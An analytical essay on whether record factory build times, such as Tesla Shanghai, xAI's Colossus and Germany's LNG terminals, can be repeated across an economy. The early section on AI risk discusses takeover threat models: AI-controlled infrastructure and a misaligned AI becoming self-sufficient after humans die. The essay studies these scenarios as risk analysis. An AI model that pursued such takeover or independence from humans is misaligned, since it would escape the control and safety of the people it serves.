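# Can record construction speeds be repeated across a whole industrial base?

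## What record builds are and what is inferred from them

A new factory usually takes one to two years to build, but a few large facilities have gone up much faster. Tesla broke ground on a car factory in Shanghai in January 2019 and had it ready for production that October, ten months later, according to Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update*. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took 122 days to bring 100,000 AI chips online at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It then doubled the number of chips in another 92 days, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*. If one car factory can be ready in ten months, how long would it take to build thousands of factories, along with the mines, power stations and steelworks they depend on?

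A *record build* is a facility famous for being built far faster than others of its kind. The *industrial base* is the mines, plants, power stations, factories and transport that produce an economy's goods and equipment. A *buildout* is the construction of many linked facilities. For example, building a battery factory along with the lithium mine, refinery and power lines that feed it would be a small buildout.

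Builders could repeat record speeds across a buildout in two ways. In *serial repetition*, they complete one record-speed build after another. xAI's 122-day build and the 92-day one that followed might count as a short series, although the second extended the first. In *stacking*, builders carry out many record-speed builds at the same time. Stacking is harder because a hundred simultaneous builds need a hundred crews, each with equipment arriving on time, whereas one experienced crew might manage a long series.

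### Why the speed of building matters for AI risk

If AI systems and robots could do all the work that people now do, the growth of physical production would depend mostly on how fast factories and machines could produce more factories and machines. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that such an economy could double its output roughly every year, and in well under two years even with construction delays. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, finds a similar first doubling time for robots and connects this to *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. Davidson and Hadshar write that many routes to takeover involve new physical infrastructure under AI control. All else equal, faster industrial growth therefore brings forward the date at which AI could overthrow humanity.

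In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra describes a population of AIs that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need chips, power plants, and robots to maintain and extend both. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would also destroy themselves. People would have years to notice and intervene if reaching it took years of mining and factory construction, but far less time if it took months. Cotra suggests watching for steps that a misaligned AI might take towards self-sufficiency.

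This covers many takeover scenarios, but not all. Cotra also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Slow construction would offer little protection in that case, because the AIs would be using the existing industrial base.

Estimates of how long AI will take to become self-sufficient differ by decades. In the published conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a median of 50. Lee's estimate rests partly on the time it takes to build factories, get approvals and scale up production. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a fully capable humanoid prototype and a fleet of 100 million or a billion. But the two also disagree about robot hands, the cost of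 repairs, and how much industrial know-how has never been written down, so agreeing on build times would close only some of the gap.

Both sides of this argument cite record builds. *Build-speed optimists* expect AI to make very fast construction normal, though they may still consider AI dangerous. Binder, for one, investigates existential risks from it. *Takeover-skeptics* doubt that AI could seize control, in this case because physical industry is slow to build. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the longer analysis behind the growth estimate above, says "Current best practice for large industrial facilities is about six months of construction". On the skeptics' side, Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022) responds to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that a superhuman AI could kill everyone quickly. Sokolsky proposes to "look at the fastest known examples of novel engineering"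 and takes them from a list of fast projects kept by Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, but argues that even these drew on decades of earlier work.

Binder and Sokolsky measure slightly different things. Binder considers building factories of a known type, while most of Sokolsky's examples are new products, such as a fighter aircraft that Lockheed designed and built in 143 days, and the iPod, which took 290 days from first designs to launch. An AI building a thousand more factories of an existing design would not need to repeat the design work, but for something wholly new it would have to do that work before construction could start.

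### Where the clock starts and stops

*Build time* means the time from the start of work on site to a stated end point, such as first production. Every build time needs a named end point, as the Shanghai factory shows.

Binder cites this factory in support of the six-month figure, giving its construction time as 168 days. In the second part of the same series, the six months run from groundbreaking to operation. But Tesla counted ten months from groundbreaking to "production ready", and the factory was then making cars only on a trial basis while the company worked to finalise its manufacturing licence.

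The number 168 is also a record, but for connecting Tesla's plant to the grid rather than building it. According to Gasgoo, a Chinese car-industry news site relaying the state news agency Xinhua, 168 *workdays* passed between Tesla's application for a power supply and the start of supply. The job involved a substation and 55 kilometres of cable. Bloomberg's *Tesla's China Plant Is Hooked Up to State Grid Power Supply* (2019) reports that State Grid, the utility that did the work, put it at six months and ranked it among its quickest.

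Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) gives two endpoints for the 168 working days, which probably explains how they came to be confused. The body of the article counts the days from permits to the electricity hook-up, while the line beneath the headline counts them "from permits to a finished plant". Binder's post also changes "working days" to "days". At five working days a week, 168 working days is nearly eight months, compared with five and a half months for 168 calendar days.

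Ten months is still very fast for a car factory, but it is two-thirds longer than six, and the plant was still well short of full capacity at that point. Bloomberg reported that the power line opened in October carried enough electricity for preliminary production, and that State Grid planned to increase the supply eightfold before the factory ran at capacity. "Production ready" is therefore too early an end point for estimating when a new factory will begin to add substantially to an economy's output.

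In an announcement reproduced by Fortune (2024), Musk said the Colossus training cluster came online after 122 days "from start to finish". The end point is reasonably clear, but the starting point is less so. Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer* notes that the data centre occupies a former Electrolux manufacturing site, so xAI did not begin with bare ground. The same article gives 19 days for deploying the chips, but this covers only one stage of the work and would greatly understate the build time.

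### Three meanings of "bound"

It is common to treat a record as some kind of bound on how fast people can build. The word runs together three claims:

- (a) Builders can finish a facility of this kind that fast.
- (b) Nobody can finish one any faster.
- (c) Other builders will come to work at that pace.

Some notation helps to separate these claims. For some kind of facility, with the start and end points fixed, let *m* be the shortest build time that anyone could achieve, *r* the record, and *t* the typical build time at some future date. Claim (a) is that *m* ≤ *r*, which must be true because the record was achieved. Claim (b) is the much stronger claim that *m* = *r*. Claim (c) is that *t* will be close to *r*. We also know that *m* ≤ *t*, because a typical build can't beat the fastest possible one. But we can't infer from these two inequalities how far apart *r* and *t* are, or even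 which is larger.

Claim (a) is still useful. Advisers told xAI that its data centre would take 24 months, and the company built it in 122 days, so 24 months was not a physical minimum. Strictly, this proves only that somebody can build such a data centre in 122 days in circumstances like those in Memphis.

Claim (b) would help a takeover-skeptic who wants to establish a minimum build time, but a record can't establish one. It depends on how hard people tried and what tools they had, and it can be beaten. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock, with logistics planned by AI, could plausibly cut construction to between three and six months. Davidson and Hadshar expect that building factories in weeks would add very large costs and probably require new technology. These are conjectures, but no existing record refutes them. To refute them, a skeptic needs a reason why a particular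 step can't go faster. A commenter whom Sokolsky quotes gives a partial reason, which is that a complex chip spends roughly 14 to 24 weeks on the production line and physical limits will stop even a superintelligence from shortening that indefinitely. The commenter doesn't say whether it could fall to ten weeks or to one.

Optimists need claim (c), or something near it, and the phrase "best practice" makes it easy to assume without noticing. A best practice is ordinarily a method that others can copy, but a record may come from circumstances that nobody else can arrange. Binder's forecast of three to six months doesn't rest on the Tesla example alone, since it also assumes robot labour and better planning that no builder has today. But the example makes the forecast look like a modest improvement on something builders already know how to do. The improvement looks less modest when the starting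 point is ten months instead of six.

### From one record to a whole buildout

Five more premises are needed to get from claim (a) to the conclusion that a large part of the industrial base could be built at record pace.

1. **The record is informative about ordinary builds.** People hear about Shanghai and Memphis because those builds were extreme. The premise is that the fastest case still reveals something about the time that the next factory, or the average one, will take.

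2. **Other builders can recreate its conditions.** These *enabling conditions* are the circumstances that made a record possible, such as a ready site, first call on equipment, or official backing. In Shanghai the last of these was conspicuous: an analyst quoted by Bloomberg Businessweek took the speed with which Tesla acquired land and secured loans from state-owned banks as a sign of Beijing's strong support.

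3. **Speed survives repetition.** A team that has built fast once must be able to do it again, on other sites and eventually with other people. Practice might make later builds faster still. It is also possible that the first was fast because of an effort that nobody can sustain.

4. **Many builds can be fast at once.** This is the premise about stacking. A builder who jumps the queue for transformers or skilled electricians finishes sooner, but everyone behind in the queue finishes later, and a thousand builders can't all be at the front.

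5. **Chains of dependent plants do not cancel the gain.** Some plants can't start work, or can't even go up, until others are running. Take a chain of four, each of which must be finished before work on the next begins. At six months apiece the chain takes two years, and at eighteen months apiece it takes six. Record speed still divides the total by three, but the wait for the last plant is four times the record.

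Each of these could be true in some cases and false in others. The fourth might hold for warehouses but not for power stations, or for ten simultaneous builds but not for a thousand. AI might also help with some of them much more than with others. Capable robots could supply planning and labour in quantity, but a shortage of transformers ends only when somebody builds more transformer factories.

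The failure of a premise would not restore claim (b) either. If builders today can't repeat their records across an industry, a buildout with today's methods will be slower than the records suggest. That supports the skeptic's case, but it leaves open how fast an economy with different methods could build. The next sections examine the five premises in order, using the AI data centres built since 2024 to test the fourth, and then the growth models and takeover arguments that depend on those premises.

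## What the fastest build says about ordinary builds

Patrick Collison's well-known web page "Fast", the source of Sokolsky's examples, lists 24 records, most with a count of days. They include the Eiffel Tower (793 days), the Pentagon (491 days), the Alaska Highway (234 days), the first version of the Unix operating system (three weeks) and a year in which Shenzhen gained a million residents. Only one entry, the wartime California shipyard Marinship, is a plant that makes goods. It completed its first ship 197 days after the telegram that started the project.

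Collison asks readers to send him more entries, so a project reaches the page only if it was fast, it succeeded, and Collison or a reader knew of it. That suits a page meant to show what people can do, but the page can't show how often they manage it. Suppose ten companies each set out to build a factory in six months. One succeeds, six take two years, and three run out of money before finishing. Only the first company could appear on a list like Collison's. A reader would learn that six months is possible, but not that nine of the ten companies missed the target. Inferring typical speeds from such a list would be *selection bias*, the error of judging a whole group by members noticed because they are extreme.

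Sokolsky used the page as a guide to the fastest builds, but it is also an uncertain guide to those, because faster cases may exist that nobody has sent in. Collison notes that a disproportionate share of the physical infrastructure on the page dates from before 1970, and points to several possible explanations, mostly to do with American regulation and interest groups. These may be right, but people have also had more time to write books about older successes, and many of his entries come from books.

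### How luck alone can produce a record

Anyone who looked only at the fastest builds would be misled, even with a complete list. Suppose that factory build times are *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of 24 months and a standard deviation of the logarithm of 0.5. About two-thirds of builds then take between 15 and 40 months. Suppose also that every builder is equally good, and that build times differ only because of weather, permits, late deliveries and other things outside the builder's control.

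The fastest of *n* builds will then typically take

24 × exp(−0.5 × *z*) months,

where *z* is how many standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve the most extreme of *n* draws usually falls. For 1,000 builds *z* is about 3.24, so the fastest takes 24 × exp(−1.62), or just under five months. That is five times faster than the median, and people would naturally want to know how the builder did it. But this builder did nothing that the other 999 didn't do.

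| Number of builds | Fastest build (months) | Median build (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1 | 24 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 24 |

The record build time falls by more than two-thirds between the first row and the last, while ordinary builds get no faster. An industry that builds more factories will therefore keep breaking its records even if nobody learns to build faster.

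These numbers are invented, but their mean of 27 months is realistic. The Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction* gives an average of 27.7 months for American factories worth $100 million or more and completed in 2024–2025. The spread is more of a guess, and the record depends heavily on it. With a log standard deviation of 0.3, the fastest of 1,000 builds would take about nine months, and with 0.7 it would take two and a half. The lognormal curve also has no minimum above zero, so with enough builds it predicts a factory finished in days, even though concrete needs time to harden. The example shows that luck could explain a large gap between the record and the median, but not whether it does or how fast anyone could possibly build.

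Suppose a company hires the record-holder to build another factory. If all builders are equally good, the median time for that build is 24 months, the same as for any other builder. If builders differ, let *s* be the share of the variation in log build times that comes from lasting differences between them; the rest comes from chance. The median time for the record-holder's next build is then 24 × exp(−0.5 × 3.24 × *s*) months. This is 16 months if *s* is a quarter, 10.7 months if *s* is a half, and 7.1 months if *s* is three-quarters.

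Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Whoever comes first out of a thousand was probably both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over. Even if the company had hired the best builder in the industry, it probably wouldn't get another five-month factory. But with *s* at a half, it would still get its factory in less than half the usual time, so the record would have been worth knowing about.

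### The choice of clock

Some of the gap between records and ordinary builds comes from timing them differently. On Collison's page, the Alaska Highway's 234 days cover construction alone, while the roughly 7,600 days for the slow project he compares it with, a bus lane on Van Ness Avenue in San Francisco, run from the first proposal to the opening. He times France's first high-speed railway from the government's approval of the plan, but California's from the founding of its rail authority. If all were timed the same way, the slow projects would probably still look slow, but not by as much.

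Tesla's Shanghai plant is a more consequential case because Binder cites its 168-day figure to support a forecast about whole economies. The figure actually counts only the working days spent connecting the plant to the grid. The Project Management Institute's *Tesla Gigafactory Shanghai* (2020) correctly gives 168 working days "from permitting to final electrical work", but in a sentence about the team completing the whole $2 billion project. The power came on in October 2019, and 168 working days earlier was roughly February, so the count seems to have started after construction did.

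There are better end points for timing the plant itself. DW's *Tesla delivers first China-made Model 3* (2019) counts 357 days from the start of construction to the day the first 15 buyers, all Tesla employees, received their cars. The table compares three versions of the build time with the American average of 27.7 months and the lognormal example above.

| Version of the Shanghai build time | Months | Speed relative to US average | Share of builds this fast in the example |
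|---|---|---|---|
| "168 days" (mistaken) | 5.5 | 5.0 times | 1 in 600 |
| Groundbreaking to "production ready" | 10 | 2.8 times | 1 in 25 |
| Groundbreaking to first cars handed over | 11.7 | 2.4 times | 1 in 13 |

By the mistaken figure, Tesla built at a speed almost nobody ever matches, but by either of the others, a busy industry might see that speed every year. The comparison is rough, and it is unfair to Tesla in one way, because the American factories in this group cost $238 million on average, a fraction of the price of the Shanghai plant, and bigger projects tend to take longer. Counting from an earlier date would make Tesla look slower. According to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019), the company signed its agreement with the city in July 2018, some 17 months before the first buyers got their cars.

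### How long ordinary builds take

For IndustryWeek's *Building at the Speed of Now* (2023), a journalist tried to find the average time to build a manufacturing plant but couldn't get a solid answer. Census Bureau tables give a partial answer for the United States, and they show little change. Factories worth $10 million or more that were completed in 2018–2019 took an average of 18.7 months, and those completed in 2021–2022 took 17.9. For 2024–2025, the Census Bureau split this group in two. Factories below $100 million took an average of 18.4 months and larger ones 27.7, so the combined average must have been at least 18.4. American factory builders as a group have not sped up since Tesla built its Shanghai factory.

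VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, timed 635 new chip factories, or *fabs*, built worldwide between 1990 and 2020, which is close to a full count. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Regional averages ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in South-East Asia, so the slowest region took only about a third longer than the fastest.

VerWey's count leaves out expansions of existing fabs and any fab that had not reached production by December 2020, including those that companies abandoned. Of the fabs begun in 2018 or 2019, only the quicker ones reached production in time to be counted, which probably makes construction in the last decade look faster than it was.

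Comparisons between countries also depend on measuring construction time the same way in each. In VerWey's data for 2010–2020, new fabs took 918 days in the United States and 642 in Taiwan, so the American fabs took 43 percent longer. Semiconductor Digest reports a wider gap from an industry speaker, who gave 38 months for American fabs and about 20 for a very large fab in Taiwan. But the American figure includes permitting and design, and the Taiwanese figure is for a single fab, which the speaker presumably chose because it was built quickly.

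The largest recent dataset, used in *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025), covers 106,626 construction projects in India, from steel plants to irrigation canals, of which 42,691 were complete by March 2022. Among the completed projects, the median time from announcement to completion was two and a half years, and the mean was about three and a half. One in ten took ten years or more. Manufacturing was among the quicker sectors. A project that cost 1 percent more took about 0.18 percent longer, so a project that cost ten times as much took about 50 percent longer.

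If these times were lognormal, the gap between mean and median would imply a log standard deviation of about 0.85, well above the 0.5 in the example. Some of this spread comes from mixing railways with warehouses, so the spread for factories alone is probably smaller.

Fernandes and Rigato warn that completed projects may differ systematically from the rest. Sponsors shelved or abandoned about 5 percent of all the projects, and the data collectors lost track of 31 percent. Others were still under construction when the data ended, and slow projects are the most likely to have been unfinished then. Ordinary Indian projects may therefore take longer than the published figures.

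Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford scholar of large projects, has built a database that compares projects' results with what was promised. When strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* described it, it held more than 16,000 projects, and 91.5 percent of them had gone over budget, over schedule or both. By July 2026 it held more than 22,000. The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) reports that half of these came in on budget, 8 percent came in both on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also delivered the promised benefits. So 42 percent of all projects kept to their budgets but finished late, which suggests that schedules are harder to keep than budgets.

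However, a late project isn't necessarily a slow one. A factory planned for 12 months and finished in 14 counts as late, while a dam that takes exactly its planned ten years counts as on time. The database therefore can't provide a typical build time, but it does suggest that anyone who plans a buildout around record times should expect to miss the schedule. The database's make-up is also unclear. The number of countries is 136 in the strategy+business article and 126 in the Project Management Institute's, although the number of projects had grown in between. Flyvbjerg's co-author Dan Gardner puts it at more than 160 in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). These figures may reflect different versions of the data or different ways of counting, but the inconsistency makes it hard to judge whether the sample is representative.

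Some of the misses are enormous. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) finds that cost overruns on IT projects follow a *power law*, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Managers who assume something like a bell curve will, according to the paper, grossly underestimate the extreme overruns. This evidence is on IT costs, and factory build times may be less extreme, although the Indian projects also have a long tail. With a tail like that, a planner who multiplies the typical build time by the number of builds will underestimate the total.

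An older study, *The Facts About Time-To-Build* (Koeva Brooks, 2000), found far fewer delays. It used newspaper and trade journal articles about new plants, and found an average time to build of around two years in most industries. Only 9 percent of the firms delayed or abandoned their projects, which is hard to reconcile with Flyvbjerg's figures. The sampling may explain part of the difference, since the firms were all in Compustat, a database of mostly listed companies, and the trade press may never report that a plant is four months late. The two-year average agrees reasonably well with the Census and chip data, so it is probably more reliable than the 9 percent.

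### Luck or method

Optimists about build speed reasonably reply that builders differ, and that a fast build may come from a method, such as a standard design, more planning or crews working around the clock. If others can copy the method, the record shows how fast the average build could become.

There is evidence that speed is partly a skill. *Learning, Knowledge Transfer, and Technology Implementation Performance* finds that experienced firms built memory-chip plants faster. Construction also became faster as the whole industry gained experience, which suggests that know-how spreads. Plants that used the newest technology took longer. *Fast-mover advantages* (Hawk, Pacheco-De-Almeida and Yeung, 2013), which studies firms entering the liquefied natural gas market, goes further and treats speed as a capability intrinsic to some firms.

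Builders can also finish faster by spending more. Fernandes and Rigato mention that the Pentagon, one of Collison's entries, had crews on site day and night and cost $63 million against a budget of $35 million. Their own evidence comes from an audit of Indian banks that began in 2015 and forced many of them to set aside money against bad loans. Firms that borrowed from the worst-hit banks had less access to credit, which gave them a reason to finish the projects they had started and begin earning from them. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's exposure to these banks raised its projects' chance of completion in any given quarter by 6 percent and cut the number of new projects by 7.5 percent. So build times are partly a choice, but the 6 percent effect is far smaller than the fivefold gap in the lognormal example.

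Tesla's later battery plant in Shanghai also fits the idea that fast builds come from a method rather than luck. It produced its first unit nine months after Tesla acquired the land, compared with 12 for the car factory, according to the Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation*. In the lognormal example, chance produces a build of nine months or less only once in 40 times, so two quick builds in a row are hard to explain by luck alone. But a battery plant may be easier to build than a car factory. The same local authority also supported Tesla both times, so we can't tell from these two builds whether the speed came from Tesla or from Shanghai.

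A long series of builds by the same builders, all timed the same way, could most directly separate luck from method, because it would measure *s*. The Indian data give a loose upper limit on *s*. Fernandes and Rigato find that differences between sponsors account for at most half of the variation in build times, and part of that is not skill, since a railway company's projects are slow partly because they are railways. If *s* is at most a half, the record-holder in the example should expect to need at least 10.7 months next time.

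A simpler test is to check who built the fastest projects. If they were fast by luck, each builder's share of the fastest 20 out of 1,000 should roughly match its share of all 1,000. Luck is a poor explanation if a handful of firms built most of the 20, on different sites in different countries.

Neither test shows that other builders can copy the method. To show that, researchers would have to record which builders adopt it before the results are known, then follow all of them, including those that give up. Most published advice on building fast is not based on such tracking. Alexander Budzier, Flyvbjerg's long-standing co-author, told the Project Management Institute that projects which meet their targets for time, budget and benefits spend 20 to 30 percent of their cost on planning, while most spend 3 to 5 percent. These successes are about one project in 200, perhaps 110 in the whole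 database. Heavy planning may well be the reason they succeeded, but the comparison leaves out how many projects planned just as heavily and failed.

If a method spreads, the median build time should fall along with the record. Average build times for fabs show that this can happen, though slowly. In China the average fell by about a tenth, from 747 days in 2000–2010 to 675 in 2010–2020, while the number of new fabs rose from 75 to 95. In the United States the average rose by 38 percent between the 1990s and the 2010s, even though American firms could study faster builders abroad throughout that period.

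Luck may be less of an obstacle than it sounds. In the lognormal example, it stands for everything the builder didn't control, such as a permit that came through early or a transformer that happened to be in stock. A government could choose to issue permits early, and a supplier could keep transformers in stock. If they did, ordinary builds could get closer to the record even though no builder has a special method.

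## How often the conditions for a fast build occur together

An early permit saves little time if the transformer arrives late, so a record build usually needs several favourable circumstances at once. Eight enabling conditions recur in accounts of fast builds:

- a ready site
- a design settled before work begins
- power available when the plant needs it
- quick permission from the authorities
- first call on equipment
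- a large workforce
- one person or body with the power to decide
- money to spend on haste

The number of projects likely to meet all of these conditions depends on how common each one is and whether they tend to occur together.

### The arithmetic of coincidence

Suppose that a fast build needs five of the conditions, that each is present in 30 percent of projects, and that they occur independently of one another. Then about 0.24 percent of projects (0.3⁵), or one in 410, would have all five. If a fast build needs all eight conditions, about one project in 15,000 would have them all.

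Improving one condition at a time does little. If a government guaranteed quick permission to every project, the share with all five conditions would rise from 0.24 to 0.81 percent. For half of all projects to have all five, each condition would have to be present in 87 percent of them. The 30 percent figure for each condition is invented, and the result is sensitive to it. At 50 percent, all five would occur together in about 3 percent of projects.

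The assumption of independence is much too pessimistic, though. A war, a determined government or one rich firm can supply several conditions at a stroke. Suppose that one project in ten has a backer like this, and that each condition is present in 90 percent of the projects with a backer. To keep each condition at 30 percent overall, it must be present in 23.3 percent of the other projects. The share with all five is now

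0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × 0.233⁵ ≈ 0.060, or 6 percent.

That is 25 times the earlier figure, even though no single condition has become more common. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of backers.

| Share of projects with a backer | Share with all five conditions |
|---|---|
| None (conditions independent) | 0.24% |
| 1% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 17.7% |

When one project in ten has a backer, 99 percent of the projects with all five conditions are backed. Even so, four in ten backed projects lack at least one condition. If the backer loses interest, a project's chance of having all five drops from 59 percent to 0.07 percent. A builder trying to repeat a record elsewhere, or a few years later, should therefore worry less about the eight conditions separately than about whether whatever supplied them the first time is still there.

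### Tesla outside Shanghai

Tesla's two quick builds in Shanghai don't show whether the speed came from the company or the city. Its factories in Texas and at Grünheide, near Berlin, help to answer this because both had Tesla's money and chief executive behind them. Tesla could also copy its Shanghai factory, which Musk described as a template for future growth, according to the Project Management Institute.

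Voigt (2021), in *How gigafactory construction is happening at lightning speed*, quotes a contractor who recalls Musk announcing in 2019 that he wanted the Grünheide factory built faster than the one in Shanghai. Tesla planned to finish in 2021 but opened the factory in March 2022, the same month the state of Brandenburg gave its final environmental approval.

| Tesla plant | Work began | End point | Months |
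|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, cars | January 2019 | First cars handed over, December 2019 | 12 |
| Grünheide, cars | Late May or July 2020 | Opening, March 2022 | 20–22 |
| Texas, cars and batteries | July 2020 | Opening, April 2022 | 21 |
| Shanghai, batteries | 23 May 2024 | Test production, 27 December 2024 | 7 |

The Project Management Institute says Tesla broke ground at Grünheide in late May 2020, while Voigt says construction started in July. By either date, Grünheide took at least two-thirds longer than Shanghai. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, because Barnard's *How the world’s biggest EV battery gigafactories are being built so quickly* gives Grünheide about a quarter of Shanghai's floor area, though the Shanghai figure may include later extensions. The Texas dates also come from Barnard.

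Several conditions did change. Tesla needed permission from different authorities, and it had a different workforce. China Construction Third Engineering Bureau, part of a giant state builder, built the Shanghai factory. Consultants told Barnard that firms like this would struggle abroad without local connections and manpower, and are unlikely to try because they have so much work at home. The pandemic also disrupted the project in Germany. Voigt reports that 30 Tesla engineers had to leave the country overnight in 2020 and continue working from the United States. But the pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because around the same time Tesla put up the main building for the second phase of its Shanghai factory in less than five months.

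Barnard's list also includes plants built by other companies. General Motors and LG took 27 months to build a battery factory in Ohio, and Northvolt took 31 months to build one in northern Sweden, so Tesla was faster than both in roughly similar surroundings. Its lead is probably smaller than it looks, because battery cells need exceptionally clean, dry rooms, which complicate construction. The Chinese carmaker BYD began a very large battery plant in western China in June 2018 and finished it in 2019, taking at most 18 months. With so few plants this is only suggestive, but Tesla's speed in China seems to have come partly from the company and more from building in China.

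The firm behind the Shanghai factory supplied money, a decision-maker and a design, and the city supplied permission, land and a workforce. If one project in ten has such a firm and one in ten has such a location, only one in a hundred would have both if the two were independent. Firms in a hurry seek out places that will help them, which raises that share but is also a reason to expect fast builds to cluster in a few places.

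Tesla seems to have built its Shanghai battery plant no faster than its earlier car factory there, once the difference in cost is taken into account. The car factory took ten months to reach trial production. The battery plant took seven months, which Motor1's *Satellites reveal Tesla's 'secret' about megafactory in China* treats as a new company record in China. But the battery plant cost about $200 million, a tenth as much as the car factory. In Fernandes and Rigato's Indian data, a project that costs a tenth as much takes about a third less time, so the battery plant should have taken between six and seven months.

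### Germany's gas terminals

Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG) when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but it opened one at Wilhelmshaven that December. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called this a world record and "the new German pace at which we are expanding our infrastructure", according to the German Federal Government's *Our country is capable of new beginnings at a rapid speed*.

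The usual figure for Wilhelmshaven is 194 days. Gas Strategies attributes it to the government of Lower Saxony, which counted the time to complete the jetty, pipelines and power lines. The count ended before the ship that turns the LNG back into gas had arrived. The federal government claimed less than 200 days "from planning to commissioning", which can't be right. S&P Global's *Germany joins ranks of LNG importers in major diversification drive* (2022) puts the start of construction in May and the first gas on 22 December, at least 205 days later. Planning started much earlier. The energy company Uniper announced a floating terminal there in November 2019, planned for 2023, and revived the project in February 2022, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Wilhelmshaven FSRU*.

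About seven months from the start of work to first gas is still very quick, but the most complicated part of the terminal, the ship, dated from 2018 (IENE, *Germany Inaugurates First New LNG Terminal*). An onshore terminal, which has no ship to rely on, takes about three and a half years to build, according to Germany's economy ministry (BMWK, 2023).

The war acted as a common cause, much like the one in the example. *At all costs. Germany shifts to LNG* (2023), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, recounts how private terminal projects failed before 2022, mainly for lack of political support. After the invasion, Germany rushed through a special law that cut back environmental assessments, public consultations and permits. The state also chartered the ships and set aside €9.8 billion. Permission, equipment and money therefore arrived together, and Wilhelmshaven already had a port and an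 old plan.

Scholz predicted a "new German pace" for the terminals that would follow. The table compares their actual dates with those planned in late 2022 and early 2023.

| Later terminal | Planned | Actual | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubmin, floating (private) | Technically ready 1 December 2022 | First gas 9 January 2023 | About 6 weeks |
| Brunsbüttel, floating | First cargo late December 2022 | First cargo 14 February 2023; first gas 22 March | About 7 weeks |
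| Mukran, floating (in place of a second site at Lubmin) | Late 2023 | First cargo March 2024 | About 3 months |
| Wilhelmshaven 2, floating | Last quarter of 2023 | In operation 26 May 2025 | About 17 months |
| Stade, floating | Late 2023 | Commissioned 16 November 2026 | Almost 3 years |
| Brunsbüttel, onshore | 2026 | Possible at end of 2026, as of December 2025 | None expected at that date |
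| Stade, onshore | 2026 | Under construction in September 2026; target 2027 | About a year expected |
| Wilhelmshaven, onshore | 2026 or 2027 | Still a plan in 2025 | Unknown |

Lubmin was faster than Wilhelmshaven. Its developer, Deutsche ReGas, started construction on 20 September 2022, according to Offshore Energy's *Lubmin LNG terminal receives FSRU as operator expects start-up*, and S&P Global (2023) reports first gas 111 days later, on 9 January. Wilhelmshaven's record therefore lasted less than three weeks if both terminals are timed to first gas. Lubmin might have been even faster, but it was still waiting for permits in mid-December, after the date by which the company had said the terminal would be technically ready.

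Brunsbüttel took longer, about ten months from the start of the project in May 2022 to the first gas on 22 March 2023 (LNG Prime, *RWE*). Residents complained about noise from the ship, and its operator moved it away from the berth for a time (LNG Prime, *RWE expects Brunsbuettel FSRU to start ops this month*). The local gas grid could initially take less than half of what the ship could supply. BMWK expected a new connecting line to remove this limit at the end of 2023. Still, Germany had three terminals supplying gas within about thirteen months of the invasion, so the emergency produced more than one fast build.

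The Mukran terminal, on the Baltic island of Rügen, was also built quickly. The government had planned to put its fifth ship near Lubmin by late 2023, but local communities objected to the offshore platform. Deutsche ReGas agreed in June 2023 to take over a government ship for Mukran and received its first LNG tanker there in March 2024, according to Tank Terminals' *Deutsche ReGas Expects to Launch Full Mukran LNG Operations in July* (2024). The terminal was still not fully operational in June 2024.

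Wilhelmshaven 2 was only two kilometres from the first terminal, but it had no ready site. Its jetty stands about 1.5 kilometres offshore in one of Europe's strongest currents, and is connected to land by what Deutsche Energy Terminal, the state-owned operator, describes as a new kind of pipeline system. The pressure to finish had also eased. *Second LNG terminal in Wilhelmshaven delayed*, from heise online, says that the gas supply situation was relatively relaxed and that there seemed to be no great urgency.

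Stade had almost everything in place by March 2024. In January 2023, the managing director of its developer, Hanseatic Energy Hub, praised the port builders for working "at the new speed of Germany", as quoted in LNG Industry's *Construction starts for new LNG import terminal in Stade*. They finished the jetty on schedule in 330 days, according to Depenbrock's *Strong together* (2024), and the ship arrived three months later. But the equipment on top of the jetty wasn't finished, and the operator and the developer were in dispute over construction schedules and payments, according to Maritime Professional's *Germany is Building up LNG Import Terminals* (2025). The operator terminated the contract in March 2025 and sent the ship to Jordan, as LNG Prime reports. The terminal opened 32 months after the ship first docked there.

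The delay looks worse because the job went to Hanseatic Energy Hub on the ground that only this company could finish in time for the winter of 2023–24, according to the official procurement notice (TED, 2023). The company had been planning an onshore terminal at Stade since 2019.

When the fourth federally owned LNG terminal opened, Germany's economy minister cited the completion of four in less than four years as evidence of how fast the country can act, according to LNG Industry's *DET commissions fourth LNG terminal*. In January 2023, the government had planned to have those four and a fifth by the end of that year, according to the German Federal Government's *Latest Liquefied Natural Gas (LNG) terminal opens*.

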